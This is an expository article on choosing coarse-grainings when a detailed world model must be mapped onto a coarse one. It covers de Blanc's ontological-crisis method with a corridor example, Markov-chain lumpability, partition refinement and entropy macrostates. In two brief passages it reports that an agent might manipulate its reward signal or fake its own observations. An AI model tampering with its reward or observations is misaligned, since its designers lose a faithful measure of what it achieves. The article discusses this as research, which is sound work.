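# Choosing among coarse-grainings when a detailed world model must map onto a coarse one

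## What does it mean to map a detailed world model onto a coarse one?

A coarse-graining is a description of a system that keeps some distinctions and drops the rest. A thermometer reading coarse-grains a room full of air, because an enormous number of molecular arrangements all count as 20 degrees. People reason mostly in coarse terms and state their goals that way too. When they adopt a more detailed picture of the world, an old goal gives no guidance until someone decides which detailed situations count as which coarse ones. There is often more than one possible mapping, and two mappings can fit the evidence equally well but imply different judgments about what is worth having. Versions of this problem turn up in probability theory, statistical mechanics, the study of causation and the philosophy of mind and language, mostly under different names.

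### World models, cells and transferred utility

A world model is an internal description of an environment that an agent (any person or machine that acts to achieve a goal) can use to predict what will happen next. *General agents contain world models* (2025) counts any approximation of the environment's transition function as a world model. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for each present state and action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) also requires an observation model, which gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state, since on this account the agent usually cannot see the true state. The fuller definition is more useful here because sensor readings may be the only thing that two models of the same place clearly have in common.

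Suppose an agent has a detailed (fine) model and a coarse model of the same environment. A coarse-graining map φ sends each fine state to one coarse state. *An Analysis of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning From Abstracted Observations* (2022) also requires φ to be onto, meaning that every coarse state has at least one fine state mapped to it. The fine states that φ sends to the same coarse state form a cell. Each fine state belongs to exactly one cell, so the cells form a partition. The partition determines which fine states are grouped together but not which coarse state each group represents. For example, four cells can be matched to four coarse states in 24 ways. The choice matters because the agent's values are attached to the coarse states by name.

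Those values take the form of a utility function U, which gives each coarse state a number for how good it is. To value a fine state s, the agent finds the corresponding coarse state φ(s) and applies U. The result, U(φ(s)), is the transferred utility, and the whole function is written U∘φ. It has the same value throughout a cell. For example, if utility rises with each mile along a road and the fine model marks tenths of a mile, transferred utility is constant within each mile and rises at the start of the next. If the agent switches to a different φ, U∘φ can change even though U has not, so the agent can come to want different things without revising its preferences over coarse states.

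A coarse-graining can be stochastic, spreading a fine state over several coarse states with weights that add up to one. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) uses maps of this kind. The transferred utility of a fine state s is then the average of U(c) over all coarse states c, using the map's weights for s. The paper is about reinforcement learning, where a classic test for grouping states is bisimulation, which descends from lumpability, a condition on Markov chains. Two fine states pass the test if every action brings the same immediate reward in both and the same probability of landing in each group. A designer who applies this test already knows the reward of every fine state and wants a grouping that preserves it. But an agent with an old coarse goal has values only for coarse states, so it cannot use them to check the grouping and has to get the map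 some other way.

### Ontological crises

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is an early formal treatment of this problem. The paper defines an ontology as the model an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. The agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces that model and its goal may no longer be well defined in the new one. De Blanc's example is a machine built to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it models with classical physics as the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such crises more generally, as cases where the objects an agent values are missing from its better models. The entry *ontological crisis* on the forum LessWrong gives a human example, a believer whose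 goals came from a belief in God and who then loses that faith.

A designer could try to avoid the problem by forbidding the agent to change its model, but the agent would then not be very capable. The designer could instead define the goal purely in terms of sensory input, since the set of possible inputs stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their source. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical universal agent, does this by maximising the values in a reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because designers care about what happens in the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that, which the agent may try to manipulate. So the goal should refer to states of the world, but the way the agent represents those states changes when its model does.

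De Blanc's proposal covers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, such a model has a transition matrix Tˣ, whose columns give the probabilities of the next state from each present state. It also has an output matrix A, whose columns give the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old coarse model and subscript 1 the new fine one. The two models share their actions and sensors, which de Blanc treats as fixed properties of the agent's body. The map φ is stochastic and should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models are isomorphic (identical except for labels), φ should be an isomorphism, a one-to-one matching that preserves the structure, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly an isomorphism.

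To quantify "nearly", de Blanc introduces a second stochastic map from coarse states back to fine ones, written φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse. Each model should then be able to simulate the other. If we translate a fine state into coarse terms with φ, let the coarse model predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹, the result should match the fine model's direct prediction. The same should hold when we start from a coarse state. A fine state and its coarse translation should also lead the agent to expect the same sensor readings.

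Exact agreement is too much to hope for in general, so de Blanc measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is the sum of p log(p/q) over all outcomes. It equals zero when the two coincide, and it is infinite when q rules out something that p allows. For a pair of matrices P and Q, de Blanc adds up the divergences of their columns, which gives D(P‖Q). The best φ and φ⁻¹ are the ones that minimise

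Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The first two terms grow when the coarse model simulates the fine one badly, and the last two grow when the fine model simulates the coarse one badly. (The paper's printed formula has a stray factor in both sensor terms; its prose gives the version shown here.)

Readers asked why de Blanc chose this measure. In the forum thread *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter pointed out that the divergence is not symmetric, so it matters which distribution counts as the true one, and complained that the paper does not discuss this. Another thought it premature to look for an algorithm, because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. De Blanc had already conceded much of this in the paper, where he calls his method ad hoc, limits it to one class of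 models and admits that it is intractable for large ones.

### The corridor that grew by one place

An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and if it tries to go past an end, it stays where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five places. The places are numbered from the left, with coarse places 1 to 4 in the old model and fine places 1 to 5 in the new one.

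A map from five places onto four must merge exactly two of them, and there are ten ways to pick the two. There are 24 ways to assign the four resulting cells to the four coarse places, so even about the smallest possible change of model allows 240 onto maps. The sensors rule out most of them. Only coarse place 1 shows the left end, so fine place 1 must go there, and fine place 5 must likewise go to coarse place 4, the only one that shows the right end. The three fine places in between show neither end, so they must cover coarse places 2 and 3, which they can do in six ways.

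None of the six is exact. An exact map must give the same result whether we move and then translate or translate and then move. Suppose the agent starts at the left end, where φ sends fine place 1 to coarse place 1, and takes three steps to the right. It arrives at fine place 4 in the fine model and at coarse place 4, the old right end, in the coarse model, so φ must send fine place 4 to the old right end. But the sensor shows neither end at fine place 4 and shows the right end at the old right end. This contradiction rules out every deterministic map, onto or not. The ten partitions would fail even if we ignored the sensors, because whichever two places share a cell, one of the two moves sends them into different cells.

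De Blanc looked for an approximate map with a hill-climbing search, which starts from random maps and keeps making small changes that lower the score until no small change helps. The search found several such stopping points, called local optima, although some quite different map may score better. The best of ten runs sent fine places 1, 2, 4 and 5 to coarse places 1, 2, 3 and 4. It split the middle place, giving weight 0.503 to coarse place 2 and 0.496 to coarse place 3. Ten runs do not prove that nothing better exists, but the result looks sensible because the ends stay ends and the surplus place is split almost evenly.

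De Blanc observes that one can translate from either model to the other and back and nearly recover the starting state. This holds for the coarse places, each of which returns to itself with a probability of at least 0.85. It holds less well for the fine places, because four coarse places cannot hold all the information in five fine ones. Fine places 2 and 4 return to themselves with probability 0.715, and the middle place with only 0.276. The middle place is more likely to come back as fine place 2 (0.360) or fine place 4 (0.355).

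### When the choice of map changes what the agent wants

The choice among these maps doesn't matter for the original goal. The split map gives the right end utility 1 and every other place utility 0, and so do the two deterministic maps that keep the places in order, one joining the middle place to fine place 2 and the other to fine place 4. De Blanc notes that this result agrees with intuition. But it is weak evidence for the method, because the sensor already singles out the right end in both models, so any map that respects the sensors would give the same result.

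Now change the goal to standing one place from the right end, which is coarse place 3.

| Goal and map | Fine place 1 | Fine place 2 | Fine place 3 | Fine place 4 | Fine place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right end, all three maps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One from the right end, middle joined to fine place 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One from the right end, middle split | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| One from the right end, middle joined to fine place 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

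The maps differ only in the value they give the middle place, which is 0, 0.496 or 1. Fine place 4 is worth 1 under all of them, so an agent that can walk there freely has a safe choice. The choice of map matters when the agent's options are limited. For example, it might have to choose between the middle place for certain and a gamble that leads to fine place 4 with probability 0.4 and otherwise to the left end. The gamble is better under the map that joins the middle to fine place 2, and the middle place is better under the other two. If the probability is 0.6 instead, the gamble is also better under the split map.

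The 0.496 is a weight that helps to minimise a certain score. The agent may know exactly where it stands and how long the corridor is, so the number does not measure doubt about whether the middle place is really one place from the end, and further exploring would not change it. The agent's expected-utility calculation still treats it as a probability.

### No exact map, several exact maps, tied approximations

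The five-place corridor has no exact map, which is the simplest way for a translation to fail. The agent must accept some error, so it needs a way to measure it. The commenter's question about the Kullback-Leibler divergence is therefore relevant again, because the choice of measure affects the answer. Suppose φ⁻¹ were deterministic and picked one fine place for each coarse place. It would leave out at least one fine place that the agent can walk to, and the score would be infinite. So de Blanc's criterion forces the return map to be probabilistic, whatever the corridor's owner might have preferred.

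An agent can also have several exact maps, and then a better measure of error does not help it choose between them. Suppose the corridor still has four places, but the sensor shows only whether the agent is at an end, not which one. The agent can either stay put or step to a neighbouring place at random. The old and new models are identical, so matching each place with itself gives a mismatch of zero. The mirror image, which swaps place 1 with place 4 and place 2 with place 3, also has a mismatch of zero. If the agent wants to be at coarse place 4 and knows it is at fine place 1, it should step away under the first map but stay put under the mirror image.

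De Blanc's demands do not break this tie, because they require φ to be an isomorphism without specifying which one, and they forbid any appeal to labels. The example is artificial, since nobody needs to translate between identical models, but the same difficulty can arise with any fine model that has a symmetry. Applying the symmetry and then an exact map gives a result that is also exact.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, met both failures in a more practical setting. To keep agents from faking their own observations, Hibbard defined utility on the model that an agent learns. The designer cannot know that model beforehand, so the utility function has to contain a specification that the agent matches against what it learns. In Hibbard's first example, the agent sees two true-or-false readings and needs three hidden variables to explain how they change. Its utility depends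 on "the environment variable that is not observed". Exactly one learned variable fits, but Hibbard points out that there might have been none, or more than one, and expects human designers to know enough about the environment to write specifications that will match. That expectation may be reasonable for an agent that has to recognise a particular person, but it is less reasonable when the model changes in a way that the designers did not foresee, which is what makes an ontological crisis hard.

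Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a translation must exist. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations but explain them with different hidden variables, each of which must account for all the dependence between the observations. They prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever his may be, if and only if either observation alone is enough to work out the value of hers. The "only if" half holds because Bob could use either observation as his hidden variable, so Alice's must be a function of each. Temperature is their standard example. Widely separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and their details are independent once it is known.

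So a coarse goal about temperature has a good chance of surviving a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell add that such variables do not always exist, and that when they do, they usually hold only approximately. The mirror-symmetric corridor is the opposite extreme from temperature, because the goal there depends entirely on a difference between the two ends that no sensor reading shows.

Ties can arise among approximate maps too, and the five-place corridor contains one. Swap left and right throughout, in the places, the moves and the sensor readings. The corridor comes out unchanged, but the map that joins the middle to fine place 2 turns into the map that joins it to fine place 4. De Blanc's score gives both directions equal weight, so it must rate the two maps equally. With natural logarithms, and with the best return map for each, a direct calculation puts both at about 7.3. The split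 map from the hill-climbing search scores about 6.9, which is better. (The local optima that the search found are not evidence of ties in themselves, since they may differ in score.)

Under De Blanc's criterion, the best mapping splits the middle place evenly between left and right. This doesn't help an agent that needs a yes or no on whether the middle place counts as one from the end. Replacing the Kullback-Leibler divergence with another measure that treats left and right alike would not settle the question either, because only the goal favours one side in this example, and the score does not depend on the goal.

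## How many coarse models can the same detailed dynamics support?

The ties in the corridor came from its mirror symmetry. Most environments are less regular, but ties can also arise without symmetry. The simplest examples are Markov chains, which move at random from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the present state. A Markov chain is therefore a world model without actions. Many chains have several exact coarse versions, and some of these are not related by any symmetry.

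### The lumpability condition

Grouping the states of a Markov chain does not automatically give another Markov chain, as *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) points out. Two states grouped into the same cell may have different probabilities of moving to other cells. The current cell alone then does not determine the probabilities for the next step, and earlier history still matters because it helps indicate which state within the cell the system occupies.

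In the early 1960s John Kemeny and Laurie Snell found the condition that rules this out. Write P(s, t) for the probability of a step from fine state s to fine state t. A partition is lumpable if, for any two cells C and D, the total

P(s, D) = sum of P(s, t) over all t in D

is the same for every s in C. This common total is the probability that the coarse chain moves from C to D. Kemeny and Snell proved that the sequence of cells is a Markov chain for every possible starting distribution if and only if the partition meets this condition.

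*Software in the natural world* (2024) gives an example with four states grouped into two pairs. From any state, the system moves to one of the two states in the other pair, each with probability one half. The fine chain is random, but the coarse chain, which tracks only the current pair, is perfectly predictable because the pairs alternate.

Lumpability seems like the right test of a coarse-graining because, when it holds, someone who knows only the present cell can predict the next cell as well as someone who knows the exact fine state. In *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2016) count a coarse description as a level of the system when it is closed in this way. Every deterministic map of the five-place corridor failed this requirement.

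But some useless partitions also pass. Piazza and Rossi, in *Reasoning about Proportional Lumpability*, observe that every chain is lumpable if each state has its own cell or if all states share one. The first partition simplifies nothing, and the second gives only the trivial prediction that the system will stay in its one cell. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, make the same criticism of consistency tests in general.

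A chain can have many more lumpable partitions between these extremes. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup, 2007) lists ten for one eight-state chain, including the two trivial ones. Some of the ten are neither coarser nor finer than others. For example, one groups state 5 with state 8, and another groups it with state 7. The number is largest for a chain that never leaves its starting state, because every partition is then lumpable. With eight states, there are 4,140 partitions.

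An agent with an old coarse model can narrow the choice by looking for a partition whose coarse chain matches that model's number of states and transition probabilities. This excludes the trivial partitions and many others, though it can still leave more than one.

### Three switches and one lamp

An agent's old model contains one lamp, which is ON or OFF and keeps its state with probability 0.9 per step. ON is worth 1 and OFF is worth 0. The agent then adopts a finer model with three switches, a, b and c, each 1 or 0. Switches a and b each keep their value with probability 0.9 per step, independently. Switch c takes the value that a had one step earlier. The fine model has eight states, and the agent needs to know which of them count as ON.

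Suppose ON means a = 1. The next state has a = 1 with probability 0.9 from any of the four states with a = 1, and with probability 0.1 from any of the four with a = 0. The partition is therefore lumpable, and the coarse chain is exactly the old lamp. The same holds if ON means b = 1, because b also changes independently of the other switches. Both maps are exact, but they assign different values to half the fine states. For example, a state with a = 1 and b = 0 is worth 1 under the first map and 0 under the second.

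There are 127 ways to divide eight states into two cells. A direct calculation shows that exactly four of them are lumpable.

| What the cells distinguish | If yes now, probability of yes next | If no now, probability of no next |
|---|---|---|
| Is a = 1? | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Is b = 1? | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Does a differ from b? | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Does a differ from c? | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Whether a differs from b stays the same when both switches keep their values (probability 0.81) or both flip (0.01), for a total probability of 0.82. This gives a valid coarse model of the switches, but not the old one, because the lamp was more persistent. Whether a differs from c depends only on whether a has just flipped, so they differ with probability 0.1 at every step. Only a and b therefore match the old model's probabilities. The lamp behaves the same when ON as when OFF, so the agent could also match ON to a =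 0 or to b = 0, which makes four exact maps.

The method of Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup explains why a and b tie. If the values of each switch are written as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, the expected value of a after one step is 0.9a − 0.1a, or 0.8a. Because this is a fixed multiple of its present value, a is an eigenvector of the chain, with eigenvalue 0.8. Switch b has the same eigenvalue, and the product ab, which equals −1 when the two switches differ, has eigenvalue 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A two-cell partition is lumpable exactly when some eigenvector has one value throughout one cell and a different value throughout the other. The partition can match the old lamp only if that eigenvector has eigenvalue 0.8. Every eigenvector with that eigenvalue has the form αa + βb, which takes at least three values if neither coefficient is zero, so a and b are the only candidates.

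### A tie without a symmetry

This tie differs from the one in the mirror-symmetric corridor, where the two ends differed only in their labels. No relabeling of the switches' eight states turns a into b while keeping every transition probability the same. We can always read the present value of a from the next state, because c records it, but we can't infer the present value of b with certainty, because b might have flipped in the meantime. A relabeling that preserved all the probabilities would preserve this difference, so it could not turn a into b.

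The partition by a does not come from a symmetry either. It puts states with a = 1 and c = 1 in the same cell as states with a = 1 and c = 0, but no symmetry can exchange them because the first kind is nine times as common in the long run. D'Angeli and Donno (2013) prove in *The lumpability property for a family of Markov chains* that other chains also have lumpings that no symmetry of the chain produces. So an agent cannot assume that an irregular environment has a unique map.

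So the fine model distinguishes a from b, but nothing in the old model corresponds to that distinction. The old lamp left no record of its past, but this does not favour b, since a map onto a single lamp discards c whichever switch it keeps. De Blanc's score would favour a, because it also rewards a coarse model for helping to predict fine details such as c, but the agent's goal did not involve predicting c.

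A long record of switch c looks just like a record of the lamp, because c repeats the history of a one step late. But the partition by c fails Kemeny and Snell's condition. When c = 1, its next value is 1 if a = 1 and 0 if a = 0. *Software in the natural world* calls a chain weakly lumpable if the coarse process is Markov for at least one starting distribution. The partition by c meets this weaker standard, because its coarse process is Markov when the switches start from their long-run distribution.

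Atay and colleagues measure the difference by how much information the fine state adds about the next cell for someone who already knows the present cell. This is zero for the partitions by a and by b, and about 0.47 bits for the partition by c. So the strict condition excludes the partition by c, which an agent could not exclude by watching the lamp alone, but it cannot separate a from b, since both meet it.

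A sensor could distinguish them. Suppose the agent has a display that, in the old model, shows the lamp's state one step late and, in the new model, shows c. If a is the lamp, the two descriptions of the display always agree. If b is the lamp, the display matches the lamp's previous state only half the time in the long run, which contradicts the old model. The display also establishes that ON is a = 1 rather than a = 0. Without the display, studying the switches further would not help, because the agent already knows exactly how they behave.

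### The coarsest partition that keeps given distinctions

When lumping states, computer scientists usually start with distinctions that the coarse model must keep, such as the difference between a working machine and a failed one, and look for the coarsest lumpable partition that keeps them. This coarsest partition always exists and is unique.

When the distinctions are given by labels on states, such a grouping is usually called a probabilistic bisimulation, a notion due to Kim Larsen and Arne Skou. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) applies the bisimulation test to Markov chains with labels instead of rewards. The coarsest bisimulation merges every pair of states that any bisimulation merges.

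The standard way to find it is partition refinement, which Mohagheghi and Salehi (2023), in *Splitter Orderings for Probabilistic Bisimulation*, describe for systems with actions as well. For a Markov chain, the steps are:

1. Put two fine states in the same cell if they agree on every distinction that the coarse model must keep.
2. Choose a cell as the "splitter" and compute each state's total probability of moving into it.
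3. Split every cell in which these totals differ, keeping states together only if their totals are equal.
4. Repeat with other splitters, including newly made cells, until no cell can be split further.

Valmari and Franceschinis prove in *Simple O(m log n) Time Markov Chain Lumping* that a fast version of this procedure is correct. In outline, the procedure must stop because every split adds a cell and there cannot be more cells than states. When it stops, all states in the same cell have the same totals, so the partition is lumpable.

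The procedure never splits more than it has to. Let Q be any lumpable partition that keeps the required distinctions. At the start, each cell of Q lies inside a single cell of the current partition. As long as this holds, any splitter is made up of whole cells of Q. Two states in the same cell of Q have equal probabilities of moving into each of those cells, so they have equal totals for the splitter, and the procedure leaves them together. Every cell of Q therefore still lies inside a single cell at the end. Since this holds for every Q, the final partition is the unique coarsest lumpable partition that keeps the required distinctions.

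The method is practical on a large scale. On a laptop, Valmari and Franceschinis's version reduced a chain of about 2.7 million states to 272 in under 14 minutes. We can follow the method by hand on the three switches.

| Distinction to keep | Coarsest lumpable partition |
|---|---|
| None | One cell |
| The value of a | Two cells, by a |
| The value of b | Two cells, by b |
| The value of c | Four cells, by a and c |
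| Whether a and b are both 1 | Three cells, by how many of a and b are 1 |

In the row for c, the algorithm starts with the cells c = 1 and c = 0. The probability of moving into c = 1 is 1 for states with a = 1 and 0 for states with a = 0, so both cells split according to a. No cell splits after that, because the probability of entering any of the four cells depends only on a. In the last row, the probability that both switches will be 1 at the next step is 0.81 if both are 1 now, 0.09 if only one is, and 0.01 if neither is. The algorithm therefore separates the states with one switch at 1 from the states with none.

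Mohagheghi and Salehi suggest starting with two cells, one for the goal states and one for everything else, but the agent with the lamp does not know which fine states are goals. The algorithm returns the partition by a if the agent labels the states by a, and the partition by b if it labels them by b. If the agent supplies no labels, the algorithm returns a single cell, which makes every fine state equally good.

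Sensor readings are labels that the agent does have. If its display shows c, the algorithm returns the four cells in the row for c and drops b, because b never affects a reading. That helps if the agent could observe the old lamp. But people care about many things they will never observe, such as what happens after their deaths, and an algorithm that starts only from sensor readings can merge states that differ in those respects.

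### Approximate lumping

An exact tie between a and b requires both switches to keep their values with the same probability. If b kept its value with probability 0.88, only a would match the old lamp exactly. But the agent learned the lamp's 0.9 from experience, and it would need to watch the lamp for about 900 steps before a gap of 0.02 amounted to two standard errors. With less data, it has to allow some tolerance, so b would still be a candidate. With the original probabilities, a tolerance of 0.08 would also admit the partition by whether a differs from b.

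Tolerance is also hard to avoid because, as Piazza and Rossi note, the chains in real applications are generally not lumpable. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) describes a common relaxation, ε-lumpability, which allows two states in the same cell to differ by up to ε in their probability of moving into any given cell.

If the transition probabilities of merged states only have to match within a tolerance, there may no longer be a unique coarsest partition, even when the agent knows which distinctions to keep. Suppose three states share a label and move to a state x with probabilities 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60, and otherwise to a state y. The states x and y have different labels from each other and from the three states. If the tolerance is 0.05, we can merge the 0.55 state with either of the others, but we cannot merge all three, because 0.50 and 0.60 differ by 0.10. Either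 merger gives a partition that we cannot make any coarser.

Spork and colleagues give an example of the same form. They also describe a row of states in which each is within the tolerance of its neighbours, although the first never moves to x and the last always does. Linking states through small differences therefore cannot solve the problem. Finding a grouping also gets harder. They prove that deciding whether two chains match under an approximate grouping of this kind is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Checking a proposed grouping remains easy.

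The agent could choose the candidate with the highest score, but Liu and Zhang point out that several coarse-grainings may tie for the maximum, and that a different scoring rule or different constraints may favour a different one.

Small errors also grow with time. Spork and colleagues report that when two states are equivalent up to ε in a related sense, the probabilities of any event over the next k steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, and that some chains reach this limit. With ε = 0.05 and 20 steps, the limit is about 0.64. A partition that is accurate enough for planning one step ahead may therefore predict distant consequences poorly, so the right tolerance depends on how far ahead the agent needs to plan.

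Even after the agent has chosen a partition, an approximate lumping requires it to choose how to weight the fine states in each cell. If those states differ in their probabilities of moving to each cell, the coarse chain's probabilities must be some kind of average over them. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks via approximate lumping* (2026) shows that different weightings give different coarse dynamics. For the partition by c, an extreme case, the coarse chain keeps its state with probability 0.5 if we weight the states in each cell equally, but with probability 0.9, exactly like the old lamp, if we weight them by how often they occur in the long run. So whether c resembles the lamp depends on how the agent weights fine states that are identical in its coarse model.

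## Who or what picks the macrostates of statistical mechanics?

Physicists have to choose cells, and weights within them, whenever they calculate an entropy. Their fine model gives the microstate of a body, which is the exact position and velocity of every molecule. Their coarse model gives only its macrostate, the set of all microstates that share the values of a few large-scale variables such as volume and total energy. Ludwig Boltzmann's entropy of a macrostate is

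S = k ln W,

where W is the number of microstates in it and k is Boltzmann's constant. (Classical positions and velocities vary continuously, so there W is a volume in the space of microstates and not a count.) The formula gives every microstate in a cell equal weight.

W, the number of microstates in a macrostate, depends on which variables define the macrostates. For example, a box with two halves and four molecules, two red and two blue, has 16 microstates if a microstate records only which half each molecule is in. One observer counts the molecules in each half, and another counts the red and blue molecules in each half separately.

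| Arrangement | W when counting molecules | W when counting each colour |
|---|---|---|
| Both reds left, both blues right | 6 | 1 |
| One red and one blue in each half | 6 | 4 |

When the colours mix, the entropy rises from 0 to k ln 4 for the observer who counts colours and stays at k ln 6 for the other, although both have watched the same molecular movements.

### The Gibbs paradox

The same thing happens with real quantities of gas. Put one mole of gas on each side of a partition, at the same temperature and pressure, and remove the partition. If the gases differ, thermodynamics gives an entropy increase of

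ΔS = −nR[f ln f + (1 − f) ln(1 − f)],

where n is the total number of moles, f is the fraction that belongs to the first gas, and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. With n = 2 and f = ½, the increase is 2R ln 2, or about 11.5 J/K. If both sides hold the same gas, the increase is zero.

J. Willard Gibbs noticed in the 1870s that the 11.5 J/K does not depend on how similar the two gases are, as long as they differ. The sudden drop to zero when the gases are identical is called the Gibbs paradox.

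Counting microstates explains both figures. For two different gases, removing the partition lets each of the 2N molecules be in either half, where N is the number of molecules in a mole. W grows by a factor of 2²ᴺ, so the entropy rises by k ln 2²ᴺ, which equals 2R ln 2. For a single gas, the original macrostate specifies only that each half holds N molecules, so it already includes every way of choosing which N are on the left. Removing the partition adds only the arrangements with unequal numbers in the two halves. This multiplies W by about 1.4 trillion and raises the entropy by about 28k, compared with about 8 × 10²³k for different gases.

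The calculation requires only a decision about whether to distinguish the molecules, although textbooks have often credited quantum theory with the solution because it treats particles of the same kind as truly identical. Two gases can also differ in a way nobody has discovered yet.

### Two kinds of argon

*The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) illustrates that possibility with two imaginary varieties of argon, A1 and A2, which are identical except that A2 dissolves in Whifnium, a rare element not yet discovered. Today's physicists assign zero entropy of mixing to two samples of argon, and all their measurements agree with this. They could not tell if one sample were pure A1 and the other pure A2.

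In the next century, experimenters have Whifnium and can prepare pure samples of each variety. When they mix a mole of A1 with a mole of A2, they assign the process an entropy increase of 11.5 J/K. Their predecessors assigned zero to a process that could have been identical, down to the path of each atom.

The new figure has practical consequences. A Whifnium piston lets A2 through but holds back A1, so A1 can do work by pushing the piston as the gas expands. A second piston, made of another new element, Whafnium, lets A1 through and holds back A2. Together the pistons extract work equal to TΔS, where T is the absolute temperature. At 20°C this is about 3.4 kilojoules, enough to lift a one-kilogram weight about 340 metres.

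To an observer who knows nothing of the two varieties, this looks like a violation of the second law of thermodynamics. The argon ends with the same temperature, pressure and energy as before, yet 3.4 kilojoules of heat have left the surroundings and turned entirely into work. The informed observer sees no violation, because the argon's entropy has risen by as much as the entropy of the surroundings has fallen. Jaynes adds that someone who knew of two varieties of A2 could produce the same apparent violation for the informed observer, and so on without end.

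Jaynes concludes that entropy is a property of a class of microstates that the experimenter has chosen, not of any single microstate. Two experimenters can therefore assign different entropies to the same microstate without either being wrong. On this view, the second law means that nobody can reproducibly lower the entropy by manipulating only the chosen variables. People who have Whifnium can also keep the old variables, and their predictions will remain correct as long as they don't use the new pistons. McGlynn (2025) judges Jaynes's treatment of the paradox logically consistent.

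### The experimenter's choice

The mathematician Harold Grad had reached a similar view three decades earlier. In *The Many Faces of Entropy* (1961), he holds that one object can have many entropies and that the choice among them should depend on the individual's interests. An engineer studying the flow in a wind tunnel treats air as a single substance despite knowing that it contains oxygen and nitrogen, so ignorance is not the only reason to leave out a distinction. Grad also considers the rule that only the most detailed description is correct. If that meant the most detailed description known to science, a discovery in a distant laboratory could change the entropy of a gas without anyone near the gas noticing.

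Jaynes puts more weight on what people can measure and control, which gives the view its best argument. People with more controls can extract more work, so an entropy meant to predict the available work has to depend on those controls.

Shalizi and Moore, in *What Is a Macrostate?*, object that entropy drives physical processes whether or not anyone is watching. If entropy were only a measure of ignorance, they write, an ice cube would melt when someone became sufficiently ignorant of it. This is a good objection to the view that entropy is only ignorance, but Jaynes does not need that view. The experimenter chooses the variables that describe the ice, and the physics of the ice determines how they change. Jaynes also requires the variables to have experimentally reproducible connections between them, such as the one between a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. Not every set of variables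 meets this condition, so physics already limits the experimenter's choice.

### Macrostates with laws of their own

Other authors make that limit the main criterion. Robertson (2018) argues in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* that physicists should choose a coarse-graining because it reveals autonomous dynamics, meaning that the coarse description changes according to a law that involves only its own variables. Lumpability is the corresponding condition for Markov chains. Robertson's example of a useless coarse description is the centre of mass of everyone in Cambridge. It is well defined, but not worth having if the only way to predict its movement is to track each person and average again.

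The method starts with a probability distribution ρ over microstates and splits it into a relevant part ρᵣ, which the coarse description keeps, and an irrelevant part ρᵢ. The exact law for the relevant part then has the form

∂ρᵣ/∂t = Fρᵢ(t₀) + ∫ G(t′) ρᵣ(t − t′) dt′,

with the integral running from the starting time t₀ to t. The first term carries the effect of the discarded details, and the second carries the effect of the coarse description's own past. F and G come from the microscopic laws and from the way we split ρ. To get an autonomous law, physicists assume that ρᵢ is zero at the start, which removes the first term. They also assume that G fades before ρᵣ has changed much, so that only the present ρᵣ matters. The rate of change of ρᵣ then depends on ρᵣ alone.

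This can work even though ρᵢ does not stay at zero. Wallace (2011), in *The Logic of the Past Hypothesis*, examines what physicists must assume to derive irreversible large-scale laws from reversible microscopic ones. Robertson adopts Wallace's condition of forward compatibility, under which discarding the details at every step gives the same result as discarding them only once, at the end.

The condition fails in the spin-echo experiment. Magnetic spins in a sample fall out of step until they look disordered, then a radio pulse brings them back into line and they emit a signal, the echo. Correlations between the spins produce the echo, so a coarse description that discards them leads to the wrong prediction. Robertson says that this coarse-graining should not apply here, while Grad says that people with the equipment to send the pulse should use a more detailed entropy.

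Robertson argues that the limits of our measurements cannot justify a coarse-graining. They are not sufficient, because a grouping that matches our instruments may follow no law of its own. They are also unnecessary, because physicists derive coarse-grained laws without consulting any instrument's precision, and better microscopes are unlikely to make them change the grouping. But Robertson grants that the usefulness of a level of description may depend on human interests, and that a creature small enough to handle single molecules might not regard the second law as an obvious regularity.

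Shalizi and Moore's procedure does give a unique answer. An observer starts with some observable quantities and groups together all past records that give the same probabilities for future observations. If the present readings do not determine the group, the observer needs another variable. For example, a magnet's response to an applied field depends on the fields applied to it before, but an observer who also measures its present magnetisation does not need that history. The groups form the coarsest partition that predicts future observations as well as the full record does, and Shalizi and Moore identify them with macrostates.

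The result is unique only for a given set of starting quantities, as it was for partition refinement. An observer of the three switches who starts with c ends up, in the long run, with the partition by c. Strict lumpability excludes that partition, but this procedure allows it because it requires only that the record of observations be Markov. Shalizi and Moore accept this dependence on the starting quantities and say that macrostates are partly subjective and partly objective.

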